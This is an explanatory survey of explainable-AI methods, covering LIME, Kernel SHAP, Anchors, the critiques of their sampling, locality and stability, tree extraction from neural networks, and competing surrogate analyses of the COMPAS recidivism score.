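"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw ten photographs, each with a classifier's prediction of wolf or husky. Eight of the predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

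| Students out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

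### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with other weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's choices of σ, distance and penalty were rules of thumb. They wanted the coefficients to have three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the surrogate's output equals the target's for the input it explains. In the three-word example, LIME's surrogate gives 0.87 instead of 0.9.
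- *Missingness*: a feature absent from the input gets a coefficient of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the target changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its coefficient doesn't fall.

Only Shapley values have all three. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had estimated these by sampling, one feature at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces all of them at once if Ω is zero and the weights are

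$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

where *M* is the number of features and *k* is the number that the copy keeps. They called this version *Kernel SHAP*. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *M*, which forces the surrogate to match the target exactly on the complete input and on the empty one.

These weights don't favour copies close to the input. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one has the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and both have 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the paper, reports that the choice between LIME's kernel and this one significantly changes how the surrogate attributes non-linear effects. The three-word review is an example. If the classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.5, the coefficients are:

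| Method | Constant | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.24 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |

Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the probability by 0.4, while adding it after "not" raises it by 0.5. Kernel SHAP averages the two, giving "bad" a coefficient of 0.05. Its coefficients add up to exactly 0.4, the difference between the target's probabilities for the review and for the empty text. But it predicts the target less accurately here than LIME does. For "not film" it gives 0.85, while the target gives 0.4 and LIME's surrogate gives 0.47. Kernel SHAP is a surrogate in form, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats it as one of several ways to approximate a function locally, but its weights are meant to divide credit fairly, not to predict how the target will respond to a slightly different input.

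Lundberg and Lee's evidence reflects this aim. They asked people to divide a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 if a patient had only one symptom, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both, Shapley values assign 1 to each symptom, and the most common answer among 30 people agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME. But removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5, which a user of the model might also want to know.

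Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than direct sampling for the same precision. In Kernel SHAP, a missing feature should take values that are plausible given the known ones. Such values are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming that features are independent. That assumption produces contradictory cases, as it did in TREPAN.

### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

Readers can't tell from a linear surrogate how far from the input it remains valid. A reader who sees a positive coefficient for "not" in the explanation of "not bad" may expect "not" to have a positive effect in "not good" as well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin addressed this problem in *Anchors* (2018) by returning to if-then rules.

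An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always lead to the same prediction, whatever the other features are. Two numbers describe a rule *A* for an input *x*:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot|A)}\,[\,f(z) = f(x)\,], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\,[\,z \text{ satisfies } A\,]$$

where *D* is a distribution of altered inputs and *D*(·|*A*) is the part of it that satisfies the rule. *Precision* is fidelity restricted to the cases the rule covers, and *coverage* is the share of cases it covers. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95 per cent.

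Suppose *D* keeps each word of the three-word review half the time. The rule "contains *not*" has 50 per cent precision, because the prediction turns negative whenever "bad" is missing. The rule "contains *not* and *bad*" has 100 per cent precision and 25 per cent coverage, so it is an anchor.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. It directs new queries to the candidates that are hardest to rank, and it accepts a rule only when there is high enough confidence that the rule's precision exceeds the threshold. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method accepted rules after two queries.

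Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three data sets (income, rearrest after prison, and bad loans) with three kinds of target. Anchors correctly predicted the target's output on 93.4 to 99.7 per cent of the test cases they covered. LIME explanations did so on 65.7 to 81.0 per cent when a simulated user applied each one to every test case, however distant. The 2016 paper did not report this kind of agreement on held-out cases, but the test is harsh on LIME, whose explanations are meant to be accurate only near the prediction being explained. Anchors achieved their higher precision by covering fewer cases, with a single rule covering between 1.1 and 28.6 per cent on average.

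They also asked people to predict the target's output, which Craven never did with his trees. Twenty-six students with some training in machine learning guessed a model's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". Two tasks used the income and rearrest data, and the others used a model that answers questions about a picture. The table gives percentages after the students had seen one explanation.

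| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Attempted, LIME | Attempted, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| rearrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| first picture | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| second picture | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

The "correct" columns count only the cases people attempted. Out of 100 cases on the income task, people got roughly 61 right and 28 wrong with a LIME explanation, compared with 43 right and none wrong with an anchor. With anchors, people therefore mainly learned when not to guess. But after a second explanation, LIME users were correct slightly more often on income (89.9 per cent, compared with 87.4), although anchor users stayed well ahead on rearrest.

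Anchors work badly near the boundary between two classes, where almost any change to the input alters the prediction. For one man whose predicted probability of a high income was 57 per cent, the anchor needed nine conditions and would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

The stated precision also depends on *D*, just as TREPAN's fidelity estimates depended on its query distribution. For tabular data, the method fixes the features in the rule and copies the rest from a single real row, which preserves the dependencies among the copied features. For images, it pastes parts of one photograph over another, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting pictures bizarre.

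## Tests of local surrogates: sampling, locality and stability

Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the real data the two features are always equal. Three simple surrogates then match the model on every real input: x₁ alone, x₂ alone, and the average of the two. LIME and Kernel SHAP would also query the combinations that never occur. Fitting a linear surrogate to all four combinations, with equal weights, gives

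$$g = -0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

| x₁ | x₂ | Occurs in real data | Model | x₁ alone | Average | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Half of the queries used to fit the linear surrogate are inputs that never occur, and they make it differ from the model by 0.25 on the inputs that do. Of the four surrogates, it is the least accurate on real inputs and, on average, the most accurate on impossible ones. The best choice therefore depends on whether the impossible inputs matter, and researchers disagree about that. They have also found that LIME's explanations depend on the size of the neighbourhood and can change from one run to the next.

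### Queries that never occur

The standard LIME software splits each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training cases, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. To make a query, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's interpretable features record whether each value falls in the same bin as the input's value. Because the software picks each bin separately, it ignores correlations between features. If two features always fall in matching bins in real data, they fall in different bins in three-quarters of the queries. TREPAN drew its synthetic cases in much the same way, which probably hurt Craven's telephone trees.

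Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how such queries undermine a related method, *permutation importance*, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one shuffles only one feature's values among the cases. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the features. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests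 and networks ranked these two above the three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear regression did not change.

A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, which had a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant feature, x₂. The 200 training cases lay near the diagonal, and almost none combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. Near the data, the forest's prediction depended on x₁ alone. In the empty corners, each tree predicted an average of the cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, so the prediction also depended on x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those corners and makes x₂ look important. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to another.

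Hooker and Mentch recommended either drawing a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. They also tried shuffling the feature before retraining. All these methods produced the same ranking, and gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when the two were correlated, because each could partly replace the other. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under the standard permutation method and as quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining. Retraining shows whether a new model can predict well without a feature, but the original model may still rely on that feature.

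The problem persists. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue against unrestricted shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

Hooker and Mentch thought LIME escaped this problem because it examines a model close to real inputs. Gradients do this, but LIME's default version for tables hardly does. With the default settings that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a query that shares no bin with the input still has about half the weight of one that shares every bin.

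### Respecting the model or the data

Kernel SHAP has a similar problem because it assumes that features are independent and fills in unknown ones from random training cases. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead drew the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. One version assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another uses the training cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the input on the known features.

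Their simplest test used a linear regression on three features. They compared each method's estimates with the exact Shapley values for 1,000 test cases. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative did better once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

This result depends on how Aas and colleagues define the correct values. They use the model's expected output given the known features, which already takes dependence between features into account. The test shows that their methods estimate this quantity better than Kernel SHAP does, but not that it is the right quantity to report.

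Suppose each of the two features from the opening example equals 1 in half of the inputs, and both equal 1 in the input to explain. The model outputs 1 for this input and 0.5 on average, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features. The table gives the shares for three models that give the same outputs on all real data.

| Model | x₁, Kernel SHAP | x₂, Kernel SHAP | x₁, respecting dependence | x₂, respecting dependence |
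|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the model that uses only x₁, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever feature is learned first, because learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too. The second feature adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25, although the model never uses x₂.

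If an applicant's postcode and income always vary together, the postcode gets half the credit even when changing it would never change a lender's decision. This would mislead someone who wants to know whether the lender's model uses postcode. Hooker and Mentch warn of the same problem in plots of a model's average output as one feature changes. A plot that uses only realistic combinations of feature values can show one feature's effect as if it were another's.

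Off-distribution queries can also show how a model will behave if its inputs change in the future. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two lab tests, and a hospital replaces one of them with a new version that sometimes disagrees with the other. The three models in the table will then make different predictions for some patients. A query with conflicting test results would have revealed this in advance, but the hospital's old data could not have, because the two tests always agreed in it.

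On the other hand, a model's behaviour in a region without data may be an accident of how it was built. Hooker and Mentch's forests did respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a high importance score for x₂ was in a sense correct, but it was useless to anyone who wanted to learn what affects the outcome. Someone auditing a particular model has good reason to query impossible inputs, provided the explanation makes clear that it includes them, but someone using the model to learn about patients or customers should avoid them. The results of Kernel SHAP and of its dependence-aware versions are all called Shapley values, so a reader may not know which of these purposes a given set of values suits.

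### How local is local?

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether LIME's surrogates are really local. They trained a random forest on a standard artificial data set in which two classes form interlocking half-moons, so that the boundary between them curves. For each of three inputs, they drew the straight boundary that LIME's surrogate implied. Each line roughly followed the overall shape of the forest's boundary, so the three had similar slopes even though the boundary ran in different directions near the three inputs. For one input, the line sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped downwards.

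To quantify this, they drew new points uniformly from a sphere around each input and measured how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classes there. LIME did worse in small spheres than in large ones, the opposite of what a local method should do.

Their own method first searches outwards from the input until it finds a point that the target classifies differently. It then samples uniformly around that point and fits the surrogate to the target's predictions. This guarantees that the sample contains the nearest stretch of boundary, which a small sample around the input might miss. The table gives average AUC scores within a small sphere around each test input. The targets for the last four data sets were random forests of 200 trees.

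| Data set | LIME | LIME with narrower weights | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues tuned the narrower weights for each data set, but these weights barely helped except on the half-moons. The test favours the new method, because the method's training points and the test points are both drawn uniformly from spheres. Many of those points may also be unrealistic. Laugel and colleagues add that their measure can fail when the sphere is too small to reach the boundary.

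A very small neighbourhood can also miss important changes in a model's output. Hooker and Mentch point out that if the output jumps at a threshold far from any observed case, the model will look flat around every real input, even though its predictions differ greatly across the threshold. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) rejects a single right level of locality. It proposes letting users vary the neighbourhood and treating coverage as one of a surrogate's main properties, along with accuracy and complexity. Anchors had already reported coverage for rules.

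### When a coefficient vanishes

Shortly before their paper on the standard software, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had analysed a simplified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They worked out which coefficients it returns for a linear target, given enough queries. If the target has slope *aⱼ* for feature *j*, their formula is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

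where *m*_in is the feature's weighted average over the queries in the same bin as the input, and *m*_out is its weighted average over all other queries. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, as one would hope, and a feature the target doesn't use gets zero. But the coefficient also vanishes whenever the two averages are equal, however steep the slope.

The averages depend on the *bandwidth*, which plays the same role as σ in LIME's weights. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and the input's value is 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67. If the target's slope is 1, the formula gives:

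| Bandwidth | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 |

The target never changes, but at a bandwidth of 0.3 a reader would conclude that increasing the feature lowers the output. This narrow bandwidth puts most of the weight close to 0.5, which is nearer to the top of its bin than to the bottom. Among the queries outside the bin, those just above 0.67 therefore have the most weight, so the average outside is higher than the average inside.

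Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on a target that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ only −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished but the coefficient of x₁ did not. They also proved that the surrogate's output generally differs from the target's at the input being explained.

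The simplified version measures distance differently from the standard software. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with the software's own weights, the bandwidth has no effect on the coefficients for a linear target, but the number of bins does. Suppose a feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. Four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third, whose average is 3.3 higher than the mean of the other three, so LIME's coefficient is 3.3 times the slope. Five bins have averages of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input now falls in the middle bin, whose average equals the mean of the other four, so the coefficient is zero. In an experiment with ten such features, changing from four bins to five eliminated every coefficient.

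For nonlinear targets, the bandwidth matters even in the standard software. When Garreau and von Luxburg widened the bandwidth for a model trained on measurements of wine, one feature's coefficient changed sign. They advise using a large bandwidth because the coefficients then stabilize. A large bandwidth also protects against vanishing coefficients, but it gives distant queries nearly the same weight as close ones, which reduces the locality that Laugel and colleagues wanted.

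### Explanations that change

LIME draws new random queries each time it runs, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) therefore calls it unstable by design. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that Lee and colleagues saw LIME colour different superpixels of the same image on different runs.

More queries reduce this kind of instability, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge as the number of queries grows, but the number needed may be large. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients will be reliably close to the values they converge to if the number of queries grows in proportion to *d*⁵2⁴ᵈ, where *d* is the number of interpretable features. At that rate, each extra feature multiplies the number of queries by more than 16, though fewer may be enough.

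Explanations can also change between two inputs that are almost the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each input *x* for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

where *e*(*x*) is the list of coefficients for *x*, and *x′* is a nearby input. If two inputs are 0.05 apart and their coefficients differ by 0.2, the ratio is 4. No particular value is ideal, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

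On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs and often contradicted each other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The noise barely affected the classifier's probabilities but changed the explanations, and LIME's were among those that changed most. In general, methods that query altered inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients.

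For tabular data, the bins explain part of this instability. Apart from random variation, LIME gives the same explanation to all inputs that share the same bins, and it can give a very different one as soon as a value crosses a border. Random variation can also inflate the ratio, because dividing a chance difference between two runs by a tiny distance produces a large number even when many queries would give the same explanation for both inputs. Separating the two kinds of instability requires using many queries or reusing the same random draws.

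It isn't obvious that explanations should be stable when the model is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier wants the explanation to show the noise, while someone trying to learn about the objects in the pictures wants only the features that the classifier uses consistently. As in the disagreement over correlated features, the right explanation depends on whether the user is interested in the model or in the world.

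In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved that several explanation methods, including SHAP, have a minimum level of stability that depends on how likely the model is to be smooth near an input. An unstable explanation may therefore accurately reflect a model whose predictions change sharply between similar inputs.

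Stability also does not prove that an explanation is correct, since a method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, for which correct explanations are available. LIME's explanations were the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

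Making an explanation more local may also make it less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. If the neighbourhood has width σ and the target's gradient never exceeds *G*, the explanations of two inputs can differ by at most *G*/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. Halving σ doubles this limit.

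### Measuring local fidelity today

Many researchers have tried to fix LIME's sampling. *ABLE* (2025) lists several of these attempts and calls stability and fidelity the two critical properties of a local explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores fidelity, stability between runs and regularity between neighbouring inputs separately. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, repeats each LIME explanation ten times and finds the explanations of its fault detector very consistent.

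The choice of test inputs is still a weakness. The energy study tests the surrogate on altered copies of each input and measures fidelity by *R*², the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the typical size of the surrogate's error on 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius. Neither score measures how well the surrogate matches its target on real cases, which Craven measured in 1996.

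A benchmark that uses only synthetic queries can reverse the ranking that two surrogates would have on real data. In the example at the start of this section, the linear fit has an *R*² of 0.67 on all four combinations, while x₁ alone scores −0.33, worse than always predicting the average. On the two combinations that occur in real data, x₁ alone scores 1 and the linear fit 0.75.

Authors use "fidelity" to mean different things. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses it for a score that measures how a model's predictions change when one removes the features that an explanation ranks highest. For one tree ensemble, this score stays near 0.62 whether the test removes three features or 82. It can't be compared with a score for agreement between a surrogate and its target. Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make such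 explanations of it misleading.

The theoretical support for LIME is strongest when the model being explained is simple. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models and elementary shape detectors. It also shows that for smooth models, a superpixel's coefficient is close to a sum of gradients over its pixels. Both papers leave more complicated models to future work, so their guarantees don't extend to LIME explanations of large language models.

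## Readable students after 2015 and the COMPAS dispute

LIME's users have to read a new explanation for every prediction. In 2017, several groups returned to TREPAN's goal of a single readable model for all inputs, this time drawing on distillation methods. These groups had trained the model they were explaining or could at least query it. Researchers who studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had only a list of past scores, and they disagreed about what their surrogates showed.

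### A tree with soft decisions

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it wise to give up on explaining a deep network through its hidden units. They trained a tree on the network's outputs instead. An ordinary tree sends each input down exactly one branch, which makes it hard to improve by small adjustments. In their *soft decision tree*, each inner node *i* gives a probability of going right:

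$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\bigr)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *wᵢ* is a *filter* with one weight for each input feature, and *bᵢ* is a bias. The number β sets how sharp the decision is. If the weighted sum plus the bias is 1.2, the input goes right with a probability of 0.77 when β is 1 and 0.998 when β is 5.

Each leaf assigns the same class probabilities to every input. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together, whereas TREPAN chooses its tests one node at a time. At first, some nodes sent almost every input the same way and stopped learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each lower level, because uneven splits may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree.

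The tree classifies an input using only the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of trees trained on the true labels and of trees trained on soft targets. For the digits, the soft targets also included the true labels.

| Problem | Depth | Tree, true labels | Tree, distilled | Teacher |
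|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| outcome of a Connect Four game | 8 | 78.63 | 80.60 | – |
| capital letters | 9 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and teacher on the digits, but only a sixth of it on the letters. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, the share of cases on which tree and teacher agree. Given the accuracies, it must be between 96.0 and 97.6 per cent on the digits and between 76.9 and 85.1 per cent on the letters. The letter tree therefore gives a different answer from its teacher at least one time in seven.

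This matters less than it would have for TREPAN, because Frosst and Hinton meant people to use the tree in place of the network. In Zhou's terms, they used the network to get a readable classifier. They also wrote that the tree works "in a completely different way" from the network, so the tree's filters explain only the tree's decisions.

When the inputs are images, each filter is also an image. In a digit tree of depth 4, one node separates 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. The first filter of the Connect Four tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But a tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, and a reader has to look at eight of them to follow one decision. The letter data consist of numerical measurements with no spatial layout, so their filters don't form pictures. Frosst and Hinton didn't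 test whether people could use the filters to predict the tree's answers.

### Fresh queries along each path

Frosst and Hinton blamed overfitting in trees on the shortage of training data at the lower nodes. TREPAN had made up for this shortage with synthetic queries, and Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did the same with a better model of the inputs.

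They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training data. Each component has its own average and spread for every feature, and features are independent within a component. Like NBE in model compression, the mixture can therefore capture dependencies that come from distinct groups of cases.

Suppose two groups of patients are equally common, and each patient takes two lab tests. Both tests average 0 in the first group and 4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. A node that requires the first test to be above 2 admits 2.3 per cent of the first group and 97.7 per cent of the second. The algorithm therefore draws 97.7 per cent of that node's cases from the second group, so most of the values on the second test are also near 4. TREPAN could make this kind of correction only by re-estimating its query distribution from the few training examples at a node. With the mixture, the algorithm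 can compute the correction from the conditions on the path to the node, however few real cases reach it.

Drawing the cases is also quick. The algorithm picks a group and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that meets the path's conditions. Breiman and Shang's born-again tree method instead draws from the whole distribution and discards cases that don't reach the node. If one case in a thousand reaches the node, collecting 1,000 takes about a million draws.

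At each leaf, the algorithm queries the target on a fixed number of new inputs and finds the threshold on a single feature that best separates the target's classes. It then splits the leaf with the largest gain, giving more weight to leaves that more inputs reach. Bastani and colleagues proved that as the number of queries grows, the tree approaches the one the algorithm would build with unlimited queries. The proof does not guarantee fidelity, because even that tree may often disagree with the target.

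They measured fidelity on held-out real cases, as Craven did. But for classification they used F1, which with two classes ignores the cases that both models label negative. They compared their method with CART, which generates no new inputs.

| Data set | Target | Target's own F1 | Fidelity, new method | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| breast cancer | neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
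| dermatology | forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| dermatology | neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| prostate cancer | forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| prostate cancer | neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new method also had higher fidelity on the other six problems, which involved predicting numbers or controlling simple machines. Most of the gains in the table are small, and the largest comes from a data set of only 97 patients. Repeated extractions also produced more similar trees. With 2,000 queries per split, two trees extracted from the same diabetes model had the same test at 52 per cent of their nodes, compared with 22 per cent for born-again trees. With 20,000 queries, the figures were 67 and 25 per cent.

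Bastani and colleagues then asked 46 graduate students questions about two models extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes: a 31-node tree and a competing list of rules. The students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the rules. On one question about which conditions mattered for a particular group of patients, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65 per cent with the rules.

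Those scores show only that people understood the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues also checked the answers to four of the five questions against the forest itself by querying it on many inputs. All four answers from the tree were true of the forest, as were three of the four from the rules. Four questions are very few, but they test whether a conclusion drawn from the surrogate also holds for the target, which is what a reader wants to know.

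The tree also turned up a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted a *low* risk of diabetes for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and might have had advice on reducing their risk. The same pattern appeared in the forest and in the data. Acting on the forest's predictions could therefore mean withholding prevention from people who were low-risk partly because they had received it. (The forest was a poor predictor in any case, with an F1 of 0.24.)

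### Three readings of COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation used a public records request to obtain scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records.

Part of ProPublica's 2016 analysis compared COMPAS ratings directly with reoffending, which required no surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica also fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted whether COMPAS rated a person as low risk or as medium or high risk. Its inputs were race, age group, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later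 reoffended. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

The 45 per cent figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence. With the published coefficients, a white man with this profile has a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score, and an otherwise identical black man has a 25.9 per cent chance. If both men are under 25, the chances are 44.6 and 56.4 per cent, so the black man's is 27 per cent higher.

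The regression also can't describe the COMPAS formula, because it includes whether people later reoffended, which was not yet known when COMPAS scored them. It estimates whether people with similar records and similar later behavior got different scores. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica's reporting, concludes that the charge of racial bias was based on faulty statistics.

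Tan, Caruana and colleagues explicitly treated COMPAS as a teacher in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017). They trained one model, the mimic, to predict its scores and a second to predict who reoffended. Both were *additive models*, which sum separate contributions from each feature or pair of features, so they could subtract one model's curve for a feature such as age from the other's.

They first tried the method on scores whose inputs were known. For a published score for weapon possession, the mimic recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, they had eight features that the police said they used and eight others, including race and sex, that the police said they did not use. The mimic gave importance only to the first eight, even though the others helped to predict the outcome.

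For COMPAS, the two models treated the number of prior offences similarly but differed on race, sex and age. Relative to the outcomes, the mimic assigned too much risk to black defendants and to women, and too little to white defendants and to 18- and 19-year-olds.

But the mimic was not very faithful. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point scale. If scores were evenly spread from 1 to 10, guessing the average every time would give an error of about 2.9. A random forest did no better than the mimic, so the mimic's simple form did not cause the error. Adding 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

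Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses, and they had devised a test for this. If a missing input, such as employment, helps to predict reoffending, both of their models should tend to be wrong about the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores they studied. The test can't detect a missing input that doesn't help to predict reoffending. The successful checks on the police data only weakly support the COMPAS findings, because in those checks the mimic had all the right features to choose from, which may not be true for COMPAS.

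In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker objected that both earlier analyses relied on data missing many of the COMPAS inputs. Northpointe's documents describe the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and several subscales from a questionnaire. The public data lack the answers to all 12 questions about work and education and all 10 about drug use. If age is correlated with the missing answers, a surrogate will attribute some of their effect to age and so get the effect of age wrong.

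Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age without the missing answers. According to the documents, only current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to somebody who has no other risk factors and whose first arrest was the current one. Plotting these lowest scores against age shows the contribution of age alone. The documents imply a straight line, but the plotted line flattened at 33 and again at 50. Each year of age lowered the general score, before conversion to the 10-point scale, by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

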